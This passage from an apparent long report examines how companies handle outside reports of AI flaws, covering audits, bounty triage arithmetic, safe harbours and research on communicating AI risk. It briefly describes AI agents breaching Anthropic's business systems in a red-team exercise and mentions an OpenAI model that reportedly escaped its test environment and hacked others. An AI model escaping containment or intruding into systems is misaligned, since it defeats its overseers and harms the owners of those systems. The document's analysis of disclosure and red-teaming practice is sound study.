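| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

All three companies named in the first audit had improved, and the two it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, still made many errors on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini took this as evidence that publicly naming companies puts pressure on them. It probably does, but without 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can say how much they had improved. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so they may have improved more on portraits of politicians than on faces in general.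 IBM had measured an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own collection of similar photographs, far below the 17% that the auditors found.

Amazon disputed the follow-up. Matt Wood, a manager in its cloud business, made three main objections in January 2019:

- Classifying a face as male or female is a different task from recognising whose face it is, which is what worried people about police use.
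- The auditors had not tested the current version of the software, Rekognition. Amazon had run the new version on more than 12,000 images of people from six ethnic groups and found no significant difference in accuracy.
- The software reports how confident it is in each answer, and Amazon advised police to rely only on matches with at least 99% confidence.

The first objection is correct in that a high error rate in classification does not prove a high error rate in recognition. But the classification errors are a reason to measure recognition errors too. Buolamwini answered that a company with a biased product for analysing faces should expect its other face products to need checking.

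She also asked who appeared in the image collections that Amazon had used for its own tests. This was a fair reply to the second objection, because outsiders cannot repeat a test on private photographs. The new version may still have been better, but the auditors had tested what customers could use in August, so a repair made in November did not make their results wrong.

The advice to police about confidence thresholds concerned recognition, which the audit had not tested. Advice also only helps if customers follow it, and the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, a customer that Amazon had publicised, told the news site Gizmodo that it used no confidence threshold.

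In the spring of 2019, more than two dozen AI researchers defended the audit in an open letter and asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police. They included Yoshua Bengio, who had just won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. Amazon did not change its position. It suspended police use of the software only in June 2020, during nationwide protests over police violence, and its announcement did not mention the audit. The letter's lack of effect suggests that the company's doubts were not about the auditors' credentials.

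### Cathedral and Anthropic

Amazon contested the measurement. Anthropic accepted part of what the start-up Cathedral reported in October 2026, but disputed how serious it was and how the researchers had behaved.

Four former employees of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency founded Cathedral in 2026. OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026) describes its business as AI for American military cyber operations. The company says its AI agents found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours by using weaknesses in sales, personnel and IT software made by other companies. It says the agents reached pay and job-offer details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

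Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of these systems. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations, source code or the trained parameters of its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff had cut off access the same day. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) also reports Anthropic's complaints that Cathedral overstated the danger to national security and did not disclose all its testing. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports a further charge that Cathedral broke the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had followed accepted research practice and minimized its access to data.

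Some of these statements conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic claims that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). The successful route could still have taken less than 12 hours. Both figures are needed to judge how quickly an attacker could get in.

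Anthropic's phrase "some of" is also vague. Its monitors might have caught the agents in the first hour or the eleventh, and might have missed the most damaging steps. Anthropic's logs could settle this, as could Cathedral's records of what its agents opened. But Cathedral's report was still a draft, and neither side had named the suppliers or the vulnerabilities.

An unnamed government official quoted by Tangermann said that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could carry out the intrusion, China might not be far behind. An unknown source normally makes a claim less believable, but once Anthropic had confirmed the intrusion, Cathedral's youth made it more alarming. The official's inference is weaker than it sounds, because Cathedral had raised $160 million and had contracts with at least three federal agencies.

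The charge about bounty rules has no bearing on whether the agents got in, but it could matter a great deal to Cathedral, because a safe harbour generally protects only those who follow the company's rules. Anthropic also could not have given permission on behalf of the other firms whose software had the weaknesses.

### Where a reporter can go next

The easiest response to a refusal is to question it. Mindgard got its report reopened within days in January, and Aonan Guan persuaded GitHub to reopen his report about its coding agent by citing the product's own code. An appeal works best against a specific error, such as OpenAI's belief that an attacker needed physical access to a Mac. The main risk is delay, especially if the appeal goes back to the person who made the first decision or nobody answers it.

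A coordination centre such as CERT/CC can find the right contact at a company and notify several companies at once when their products share a flaw. It cannot order a repair. It may also decline the report, and the reporter would then have two refusals to explain.

Setting a publication date gives the company a reason to act. CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it first contacts a vendor, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90. Mindgard waited 211 days before publishing. Counting from its first email, CERT/CC's deadline would have expired on 29 January 2026 and Project Zero's on 15 March. The flaw was still in Cursor's software at the end of April.

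Whether early publication helps users more than it harms them depends on whether they can protect themselves until the flaw is fixed. Cursor's customers could open unfamiliar projects on an isolated machine, but people whose data might leak from a company's servers can usually only stop using the service. A reporter who publishes early may also lose the bounty, and publishing the details of a report made to a private programme can breach the programme's terms.

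Journalists offer an audience and sometimes an independent test, as CNBC did for Jones. They may also shorten a careful finding until it is wrong, and the person who reported the flaw cannot control the headline. A regulator can demand records that outsiders cannot see, as the FDA did at St. Jude's factory, but it may take months or never reply. Employees such as Jones, who worked for Microsoft, risk more than outsiders such as Vieito, who did not work for OpenAI, because the company they criticise also pays their salary.

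Anybody who tests an AI service also risks losing access to it. Developers commonly forbid bypassing their safeguards, and a system that looks for misuse may not distinguish a researcher from an attacker. In *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Gary Marcus and Reid Southen describe how the image company Midjourney banned Southen, a film artist, after he showed that its service could reproduce scenes from well-known films. A ban can also lock the reporter out of the conversations that prove the flaw, so Ana should save her records outside the service before she sends anything.

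### Safe harbours and coordination centres for AI

To address these risks, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies offer researchers a legal and a technical safe harbour. Companies would promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules, and not to suspend their accounts. In March 2024, more than 100 academics, executives and other experts supported better protection for independent research in an open letter (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

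The technical commitment is harder to keep, because if a company restored every account whose owner claimed to be doing research, attackers would make the same claim. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Advance approval is easier for the company to administer, but it again favours people backed by recognised institutions. An appeal would serve someone like Ana better, because the company could judge her by what she did with the flaw instead of where she works.

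A US Copyright Office decision supports their emphasis on accounts. In October 2024 the Office declined to exempt AI safety research from a ban on bypassing digital locks. An exemption would not have restored a suspended account, and the Office found that the obstacles researchers described came mostly from companies' control of their own platforms.

The 2025 paper by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, extends the idea. Besides a standard report form, it proposes that companies accept reports of a broad range of AI flaws under safe-harbour terms, and that a coordination centre pass reports on to everyone they affect. Kuszmar's experience is fairly good evidence for the coordination centre. Once CERT/CC circulated the jailbreaks in April 2025, several companies changed their services, and he did not have to find the right inbox at each one.

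But CERT/CC exists to deal with security, so a report that an assistant gives women worse career advice has no obvious place there. A centre that welcomed such reports would need people who could judge them. It would also attract slop, and its staff would face the same temptation to rely on names and style when triaging reports. If companies came to treat the centre's approval as a sign of quality, an endorsement would help an unknown reporter a great deal, but a rejection might leave them worse off than before.

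Companies have adopted parts of this. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research, under which participating organisations agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised and to relax terms of service that forbid it. OpenAI's safety bounty and Anthropic's separate address for jailbreaks give people somewhere to send findings that the security programmes exclude. These measures improve on 2024 by widening what a reporter may send, but it is less clear that they protect the reporter's account, and each company still decides alone whether somebody acted in good faith. An independent appeal would matter most in a dispute like Cathedral's, where the company judging the researchers' conduct is the one they embarrassed.

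### The refusals that nobody hears about

These cases became known because the refusals looked wrong, so we can't conclude from them that companies usually refuse reports wrongly. When a reported flaw turns out not to exist, the person who reported it has little to publish, and a journalist who tries and fails to reproduce it has no story.

Suppose a company refuses 1,000 reports, of which 950 are worthless and 50 are true. Ten of the 50 reporters with true reports persist until the company publicly accepts their reports, and a news article covers one of the 950 correct refusals. Someone who follows the news will see 11 refusals, ten of them wrong, and may think that 91% of the company's refusals are wrong, when the true figure is 5%.

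The same reader will miss the other 40 true reports, whose senders gave up. Portnoy had decades of contacts, Jones worked inside Microsoft, and Rehberger could build a second, better attack within weeks. Ana has shifts at the hospital and might well have stopped when the first report was closed. So public reversals can't show how often companies make this mistake, and readers can learn even less from them about the people most likely to suffer from it.

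A company could publish how many reporters challenged a refusal, how many of those refusals it reversed, and whether the person presenting the report, the evidence or the amount of publicity had changed before the reversal. These figures would leave out reporters who did not challenge a refusal, so someone would also have to reopen their closed reports.

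## Choosing how many reports to read, and which

A team that receives more reports than it has time to read will have to leave some true ones unread, but it can choose which reports to read first and when to stop. It can use simple arithmetic to work out when a cue such as the reporter's name is good enough to guide that choice.

### When it pays to read only known reporters

Suppose a company receives 200 reports in a month. All the figures in this example are assumptions:

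- 5% of the reports are true, which makes 10 true and 190 false.
- Checking a report takes two hours and always gives the right answer.
- The company already knows the reporter in 60% of the true reports and 15% of the false ones.

In that case, known reporters have sent 6 true reports and about 29 false ones. The company can check those 35 in about 70 hours, or less than 12 hours for each flaw it finds. The other 165 reports contain 4 true ones. Checking them all would take 331 hours, or 83 hours per flaw, which is worthwhile only if catching a flaw is worth more than that much of the team's time. A leak of customers' files like the one Ana found is probably worth two working weeks, but a misaligned button isn't.

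In general, let π be the base rate, c the hours needed to check a report, a the share of true reports with the cue and b the share of false reports with it. Each true flaw among the reports without the cue costs this many hours to find:

c × [1 + (1 − π)(1 − b) / (π(1 − a))]

The next table changes two of the assumptions. In the second row, 15% of the reports are true. In the third, AI tools have also helped unknown people find real flaws, so known reporters send only 30% of the true reports.

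| Base rate | True reports from known reporters | Reports to check | Found | Missed | Hours per flaw among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 35 | 6 | 4 | 83 |
| 15% | 60% | 44 | 18 | 12 | 26 |
| 15% | 30% | 35 | 9 | 21 | 16 |

The company reads as many reports in the third row as in the first, and finds 9 true ones instead of 6. The people applying the rule would think it was working better, although it now misses 21 true reports instead of 4.

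In the third row, the company should still start with reports from known reporters, because 26% of them are true, compared with 13% of the others. But the point at which it should stop reading has changed.

### Why a rule from 2025 can be wrong in 2026

The share of reports that curl's team confirmed as vulnerabilities rose from below 5% in 2025 to 15–16% the following spring. Under the assumptions above, that increase alone cuts the time needed to find a flaw among strangers' reports from 83 hours to 26.

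There is less evidence that true reports increasingly come from unknown people. Wang and colleagues found that more newcomers reported to Google's main bounty programme in 2025, and more of them found a bug within six months. The researchers mention AI tools as a possible cause, but Google had also raised its rewards in July 2024.

Base rates may have fallen at other programmes. In March 2026, while curl's reports were improving, submissions to the platform Bugcrowd more than quadrupled in three weeks, and most were false or poor, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The software company Nextcloud paused its bounty in April for a similar reason. A company that used another programme's base rate could therefore waste hundreds of hours if it chose curl's, or miss most of its true reports if it chose Bugcrowd's.

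### What Google's figures show

Google's programmes differ from one another too. MediaPost's *Google Paid $11.8M In Bug Bounties In 2024* says that Google received about 150 reports of AI bugs in 2024, and that one in six led to important improvements. According to heise online, 62 of the 192 reports to the open-source programme in 2025, or 32%, earned a reward. Neither figure is exactly the base rate of true reports, since a true report may earn nothing and lead to no important change.

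Other published totals are less useful for this purpose. Google (2025) counted 337 unique, valid security bugs in its Chrome browser during 2024, but that count leaves out the reports it rejected. For its cloud services, it processed 1,774 reports in 2025 and paid 143 people, but one person can send many reports.

Despite the open-source programme's 32%, Google began to demand stronger proof for some reports in March 2026 and stopped rewarding some minor flaws. On 1 October it paused product vulnerability reports. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) says that Google has promised an update in early 2027. Until then Google is directing people to its other programmes, though Keverenge notes that it still welcomes reports about the software supply chain.

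Google's data also suggest that a company can get better reports by raising rewards, without judging the people who send them. Wang and colleagues studied 957 distinct vulnerabilities that 487 people reported in 2023 and 2024. After Google raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010, the monthly number of vulnerabilities rose from about 35 to 48, and the number from reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7. The researchers couldn't show that the higher reward caused the overall rise, but the evidence of an effect was stronger for bugs in the most sensitive products, where rewards had risen most.

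The higher rewards didn't bring in more newcomers, and the vast majority of newcomers never found a bug. But a small group of newcomers who joined after the increase was unusually productive, and none of them had moved from Google's other programmes. A company that reads reports only from people it knows avoids many worthless ones from newcomers, but it would also have missed this group.

### Minimum scores

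The open-source project Node.js adopted such a rule and soon tightened it. It usually received six or seven reports a month, according to NodeSource's *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports*, but over 30 arrived between mid-December and mid-January. Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) announced that reporters would need a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. Newcomers without a Signal score could still submit at first, but on 19 February the project barred them too.

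HackerOne's older post *Improving Public Bug Bounty Programs with Signal Requirements* argues for thresholds. At the time, recipients closed 28% of reports as Not Applicable or Spam, and 10% of reporters sent half of those. This is a good reason to restrict people with bad records, as Node.js did first, but not people with no record.

HackerOne's own design let people below the threshold send a few trial reports. The platform Immunefi allows newcomers one report a day until one earns a payment. Someone like Ana, who has a single finding, could submit it under either rule. At Node.js she would have to contact the security team through the chat service Slack, which she might do if she read the notice carefully.

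Apple limits how many open reports each researcher can have. *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood* (Ticong, 2026) raises the worry that this will delay credible reports. A cap protects newcomers but holds back the researchers who find the most flaws.

### Entry fees

In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, Cohen suggests that reporters put down a deposit of about $100 and get it back if the report was at all earnest. The platform Cantina already takes deposits and doesn't return them for spam or careless AI reports.

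Someone whose report has a 1% chance of earning $1,000 can expect to make $10 by sending it, which is worthwhile if a machine writes it for almost nothing. If they forfeit a $100 deposit whenever the report fails, they can expect to lose $89. Someone with an even chance of success can still expect to gain $450, or $500 if deposits are refunded for honest mistakes.

This reasoning applies to people who want money and know that their reports are weak, but not to someone who believes a chatbot's invented finding, at least until they lose their first deposit. A deposit also discourages people from reporting flaws that earn no bounty, such as dangerous advice on drug doses, because they would risk losing money with nothing to gain.

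Oyama, Kamba and Ota point out in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) that deposits are harder for researchers without ordinary bank accounts, and that identity checks exclude people in some countries. HackerOne now requires identity checks for its bounty programmes, but not for programmes that accept reports without paying for them.

Oyama and colleagues also modelled how such barriers affect the vendor. In their model, skilled researchers and attackers race to find the same serious bugs. A barrier burdens only the researchers, because attackers never submit reports. Some researchers leave, so attackers win more races, but the vendor has fewer reports to process.

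In the main example, a higher barrier shrinks the pool of experts from about 26 to 9. If triage costs nothing, the vendor's total costs rise by 9%. Going by the published figures, the barrier starts to save the vendor money once triage makes up about 13% of the combined cost of breaches, bounties and triage. That percentage depends on the values the researchers chose, but more generally, the more a breach would cost, the heavier the triage burden has to be before a barrier is worthwhile.

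The model probably understates the benefits of a barrier such as a deposit. It assumes that the number of reports depends on how hard the experts search, so a barrier can reduce triage only by driving skilled people away or making them search less in total. A real deposit would also drive away people who send slop.

### Proof before reading

Requiring proof can reduce the time spent checking reports, though it may look like another barrier. If a working demonstration cuts each check from two hours to half an hour, the time needed to find a flaw among strangers' reports in the first example falls from 83 hours to 21. In the survey of maintainers by Ayala and colleagues, missing proofs of concept ranked third among the difficulties of reviewing reports.

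Requiring proof also catches mistakes that someone reading a report could easily miss. Some reports to Google's open-source programme described real coding errors in code that nobody could reach. A reporter who had to demonstrate an attack would have discovered this before sending anything. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* describes a similar rule for Android. Google now prioritises flaws in the parts of the Linux kernel it maintains, unless the reporter of a flaw elsewhere in the kernel has concrete proof that an attack works on Android or Google's devices.

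But some honest reporters can't supply the proof. Oyama and colleagues cite the security company GitGuardian, which reported private keys that had leaked onto the internet. Analysts closed reports as Informative because they didn't include a demonstration, which would have required using the keys to break in. A recipient could test its own key in minutes, so it makes sense to ask for a demonstration only when the reporter can give one lawfully and safely.

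Stronger proof requirements also failed to save Google's open-source programme from its pause, although nobody knows how many reports would have arrived without them.

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) proposes testing the reporter instead. The company plants bugs in its own software, and people who find one can cite it as evidence of competence when they submit other reports. This could distinguish a careful newcomer from a careless one without a past record. But Ana, who found her leak by chance while using the product, might never find a planted bug, whereas an automated scanner might find one within minutes and still produce false reports about everything else.

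### A fast lane for trusted reporters

HackerOne uses a reporter's record and the flaw's apparent severity to decide which analyst gets a report. Lee writes that in October 2026 the platform validated 92% of new critical reports within 24 hours. Reviewing some reports faster seems fairer than requiring a minimum score to submit, because people without a record can still send reports.

It may make little difference to them in practice. If the company in the first example has 150 hours a month, it will spend about 70 on known reporters and have time for only 40 of the other 165 reports. It can expect to find one of the four true reports among those 165. If the number of known reporters keeps growing, the company will eventually have no time for the other reports unless somebody reserves hours for them.

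Google holds invitation-only live events where selected researchers report flaws. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, an event for its cloud products produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report, compared with an average of about $2,000 across the whole cloud programme. The gap suggests that invited experts send much more valuable reports, but Google chose both the researchers and the targets, and it may pay special rates at events.

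Special arrangements can also draw experts away from ordinary work. Wang and colleagues mention that a large grant to a few top researchers in December 2024 took their attention from Google's regular programme.

Munro (2026), in *AI noise and the effect it's having on vulnerability disclosure programs*, wants a way for serious reports to bypass bounty platforms, especially when the reporter doesn't want a bounty. Munro says junior analysts at these platforms don't always recognise how severe a flaw is. Munro's security company reports flaws, so Munro would benefit from such a route. But turning down the bounty is still a useful cue, because a bounty hunter would have to give up the whole reward, while Ana would lose nothing if her kind of flaw earns none.

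### Hidden names and second readers

A company can use a reporter's name to decide when to read a report, then hide the name from the analyst who judges it. This would keep most of the benefit of a fast lane and stop a famous name from making weak evidence look strong, as it did for economics referees. It is easy to try because the platform already controls what the analyst can see.

Hiding the name would help little with a flaw that anyone can reproduce, but it could help considerably when the analyst has to judge the quality of the evidence, as with a report of biased career advice. However, the name may contain useful information, which an analyst who can't test the claim would lose. A sensible compromise is to record a first verdict without the name, then reveal the name and ask for a reason if the verdict changes.

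Having a second person reread the closed reports takes many more hours per flaw found. Suppose the company checks all 200 reports in the first example, but the first reader wrongly closes one true report in five. The 192 closed reports then include two true ones. If the second reader also misses one in five, rereading all 192 will take 384 hours and find 1.6 flaws on average, or 240 hours per flaw. A company that leaves strangers' reports unread would do better to read those first, which takes 83 hours per flaw.

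Second readers are more useful for selected cases, such as reports that the first reader closed without running a test. The second reader should decide before seeing the first verdict, so that the two verdicts are independent. Small projects may not have a suitable second reader. The maintainers in Ayala and colleagues' study particularly wanted bounty platforms to let them ask security experts for help.

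### Machine sorting

Lee says that HackerOne gradually let its agents close clear-cut reports, and only after they had proved more accurate than its baseline. Lee also says that the agents match or beat human analysts on these simpler decisions. The agents and additional staff helped the platform process about 2.4 times as many reports in October as a year earlier.

These are good reasons to use them, but when few reports are true, an agent can be highly accurate and still close most of the true ones. Lee doesn't say how many of the automatically closed reports were true. Having a human review a report after the reporter comments helps only reporters who are confident and still paying attention.

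A sender called ROI AI said on oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities in open-source software, that using AI agents to filter reports was "trivial and extremely effective". Bachmeyer (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, objected that if an agent discards a genuine report, nobody will fix the flaw. Bachmeyer also asked how a model could recognise hallucinations in a report that the same model had written.

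The second objection is strongest against a model that only reads the text, and GPT-5's poor results in that task support it. An agent that runs the demonstration has better evidence. But the first objection applies to any filter, human or automatic, and the only way to answer it is to check what the filter discarded.

### Random checks of closed reports

Suppose the company in the first example reads only reports from known reporters for a year. It receives 2,400 reports, checks about 414 and finds 72 true ones. It closes the other 1,986 unread, not knowing that they contain 48 true reports, 40% of all the true ones.

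It can estimate how many true reports it missed by drawing a random sample of the closed reports and checking them properly. If k of n sampled reports are true, the estimated number missed is M = 1,986 × k/n. The missed share of all true reports is then M / (M + 72), where 72 is the number already found. The table shows typical results, with approximate 95% ranges.

| Closed reports sampled | Hours | True ones found | Estimated missed share | Range |
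|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 2 | 36% | 6–66% |
| 300 | 600 | 7 | 39% | 21–57% |
| 900 | 1,800 | 22 | 40% | 30–50% |

A precise estimate requires checking many closed reports, because few of them are true. A small sample can also be falsely reassuring. If the company checks 60 closed reports and finds no true ones, the pile could still plausibly contain up to 97 true reports, more than the company found by reading.

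Noticing that a rule has gone badly out of date takes much less work. Suppose a company checks 10 closed reports a month, which takes 20 hours, and reconsiders its rule if it finds at least three true reports in three months. Under the original assumptions, it would find that many only about 4% of the time. If conditions change to those in the third row of the earlier table, it would do so about 75% of the time. Most companies that close reports by a cue could probably spare the hours for this check.

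The sample has to be random, because reports whose senders complain are not typical of all reports. The person checking a report should also repeat the reporter's steps often enough to catch an intermittent flaw.

### When several people report the same flaw

Bounty programmes usually treat duplicate reports as waste, because somebody has to spend time recognising that they describe the same problem. AI has made duplicates a bigger problem for open-source software, since many people run similar scanners on the same public code. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) contrasts how bounty programmes treat duplicates with ordinary bug tracking, where projects encourage people to reproduce one another's reports.

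Duplicate reports can also be evidence. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (May 2026), ROI AI argued that duplicates are "a good signal for prioritization". The argument came during a dispute over whether to embargo flaws found with AI, meaning to keep them secret while projects repaired them.

Jeremy Stanley wrote in April that he was tempted to give up embargoes for such flaws because others could easily find them. Clemens Lang, who works on cryptography in Red Hat's version of Linux, replied that independent groups using language models were reporting the same issues while earlier reports were still under embargo. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle later pointed to similar views among maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers.

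ROI AI had reported about a dozen flaws to one project without being told that any were duplicates, and so doubted that duplicates were common. Bachmeyer answered that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without replying, so the absence of such replies proved little. He accepted that duplicates might show that a flaw was already "quasi-public", and concluded that projects should then drop the embargo and fix it faster in public. But ROI AI thought that publishing reports would put maintainers under more pressure and help attackers.

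Secrecy protects less when attackers can run the same tool, but some won't have run it yet, and they could learn where to look from a public report. It seems reasonable to shorten the embargo when a second report arrives, especially if secrecy is slowing the repair.

How much a duplicate raises the chance that a flaw is real depends on how independent the reports are. Assume that 15% of reports are true and that a second person reports 40% of true flaws. If two people working separately would invent the same false flaw 2% of the time, a second report raises the chance that the flaw is real to 78%. If both used the same scanner and it repeats its false alarms 20% of the time, the chance rises only to 26%. But if the flaw turns out to be real, the shared scanner is a reason to fix it quickly, because an attacker could use the scanner too.

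Recipients should therefore merge duplicate reports and record how many there were and which tools each reporter used. They can also compare every newly confirmed flaw with the reports they closed earlier. If a known researcher's finding matches one that Ana sent two months before, the company learns, without extra testing, that it missed her report and should credit her.

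## Judging a general warning that cannot be tested on demand

Suppose Ana publishes a general warning instead of reporting a single flaw. She writes that if hospitals let AI agents set drug doses without supervision, a mistake will one day kill thousands of people before anybody notices. No analyst can reproduce the disaster to check her claim. The experts she might cite disagree, and most of the voters, hospital managers and ministers she has to convince have never tested an AI system.

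The persuasion models predict that such people will rely heavily on cues. A warning can also reach a very large audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, drew over 110 million views in September. Coxon accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Millions of people then discovered that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Hardly any of them could check those odds, but Coxon's employers and his resignation were cues that all of them could see.

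Most general warnings contain some testable parts. Ana's warning depends on dosing agents making rare but large errors, many hospitals using the same agent, and staff failing to notice the errors. A hospital could measure the agent's errors on simulated patients, and it could check whether staff notice mistakes by including a few wrong doses in a training exercise. Nobody can test whether all three conditions will one day occur together.

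Campaigners have found that a warning about AI is helped by an incident people can check. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (Engagious, 2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 to find a message about AI risk that would appeal to both conservatives and liberals. The message that worked began with present problems such as lost jobs, moved on to an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked others, and ended with future catastrophe. Focus groups have no control group, so they show which message people liked, but not how many minds it changed. Readers can look up the escape, but they still have to judge how far a single incident supports a forecast of catastrophe.

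### Experiments on the messenger and the message

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly varied who delivered a message about AI. Their 2,142 American participants read a message from a scientist or a news outlet saying that AI would help or harm the environment, or read no message. They rated AI's environmental effect from -100 to 100. The negative message lowered the average rating by 28 points when it came from a scientist and by 30 when it came from a news outlet. The positive message raised it by about 20 points from either source.

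The messenger significantly affected only one of the many other outcomes, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and with so many comparisons that result could easily be chance. But the two messengers were less different than they sound, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Experts can also measure electricity use, unlike the danger from systems that don't exist yet. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that people would take a warning about extinction as seriously from a stranger as from a Nobel laureate.

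In April 2026, Zhang compared a wider range of messengers in *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*. Each of the 635 Chinese participants read a mock social media post about an AI risk, attributed to an AI, scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Zhang has published the raw ratings, so other researchers can compare the six sources, but with about 106 readers per source, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

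More experiments have varied the danger described in a warning than the person giving it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk, meaning human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, did worst.

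Trippenbach and colleagues work for campaign groups and conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children. But their method only ranks messages against one another, so existential risk could come last even if most respondents took it seriously. Respondents were also choosing what would move them to act, and a person can believe a warning without seeing how a petition would help.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested belief more directly. Headlines that depicted AI as a catastrophic risk increased concern about catastrophe, but participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms. The experiments also showed no sign that such warnings draw attention away from problems like biased software, which is a common complaint about them.

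### Aggressive language

König and Jucks (2019), in *Hot topics in science communication*, had people watch a scientific debate online. In its four versions, one speaker used neutral or aggressive language and was introduced as a scientist or a lobbyist. Participants found the aggressive speaker less trustworthy and his information less credible, and felt they had learned less. They trusted the lobbyist less than the scientist but found their information equally credible.

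A speaker who loses people's trust may still persuade them. *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism* reports four experiments in which somebody answered misinformation about vaccines or genetically modified food. A neutral answer changed attitudes and intentions more than a hostile one in only two of six comparisons, and the average difference was small to trivial. In five of the six, a hostile answer worked better than no answer.

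Both results may be right, because König and Jucks measured what people thought of the speaker, while the hostility experiments measured what people thought of the subject. Someone who warns about AI angrily might therefore be disliked and still persuade. But neither set of experiments tested warnings that are alarming without being hostile, such as a prediction of the end of the world that insults nobody.

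Cheerful language can also reduce trust. In *Effects of Positive Language and Profession on Trustworthiness and Credibility*, readers of a health forum found a positive writer more manipulative and less credible than a neutral one. Perhaps readers expect anyone giving technical information to sound neutral and distrust any other tone. If so, people who promise that AI will cure every disease should lose about as much trust as people who warn that it will kill everyone.

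### Confidence and admitted uncertainty

An honest warning about future AI has to include a good deal of doubt, which may put people off. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed students the forecasts of two fictional financial advisers, who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser's probabilities were reasonably accurate, while the other's were too extreme. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, and in the last two they took confidence as a sign of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

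A larger set of experiments suggests that admitting uncertainty reduces trust only a little. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested 5,780 people in all. In the first experiment, participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain, 1,484,000. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others also read that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

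The table gives the combined results of the four online experiments. Each number is the difference, in standard deviations, from the group that saw no mention of uncertainty. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Effect on | Uncertainty in words | Uncertainty as a range |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.88 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the figure | -0.55 | -0.15 |
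| Trust in the source | -0.21 | -0.03 |

Giving a range showed people that the figure was uncertain and barely reduced their trust in the source, while a vague sentence made them trust the figure a good deal less. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers saw an article about unemployment on the BBC News website, and neither a range nor the word "estimated" affected their trust in the figure or in the statisticians.

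Those figures described the present, for which a statistician can calculate a margin of error. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) extended the work to the pandemic, in a study with 10,519 participants and two follow-ups. Giving a range again had little effect on trust, including when the figures were projections. Projections are closer to a warning about AI, but an epidemiologist's forecast for next month is still based on a long series of similar data.

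"A 10% chance of extinction" also differs from "1,484,000, give or take 71,000" because the probability is the whole claim, not a margin around a measurement, and a reader may hear it as "probably not". The experiments compared a candid source with the same source saying nothing about uncertainty, whereas Price and Stone's students chose between two rivals. A cautious researcher may therefore lose hardly any trust when interviewed alone, yet lose badly in a debate against somebody who is certain. An overconfident stock adviser's mistakes would show up within months, but a person who is overconfident about the distant future of AI can go uncorrected for much longer.

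When experts disagree, practical advice may help more than another number. The review *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* mentions a Canadian study about a fictitious micro-organism in tap water. Participants trusted the government slightly more when it called the organism a potential risk and recommended precautions.

### Scientists who ask for policies

Many people who warn about AI also want something, such as a new law or a pause in development, and asking for it could make a scientist look like a campaigner. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested this with a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson. The sample was 1,235 Americans, according to The Scientist's *The Science of Science Advocacy*. Each read Wilson's biography and one Facebook post, a co-author writes in The Conversation.

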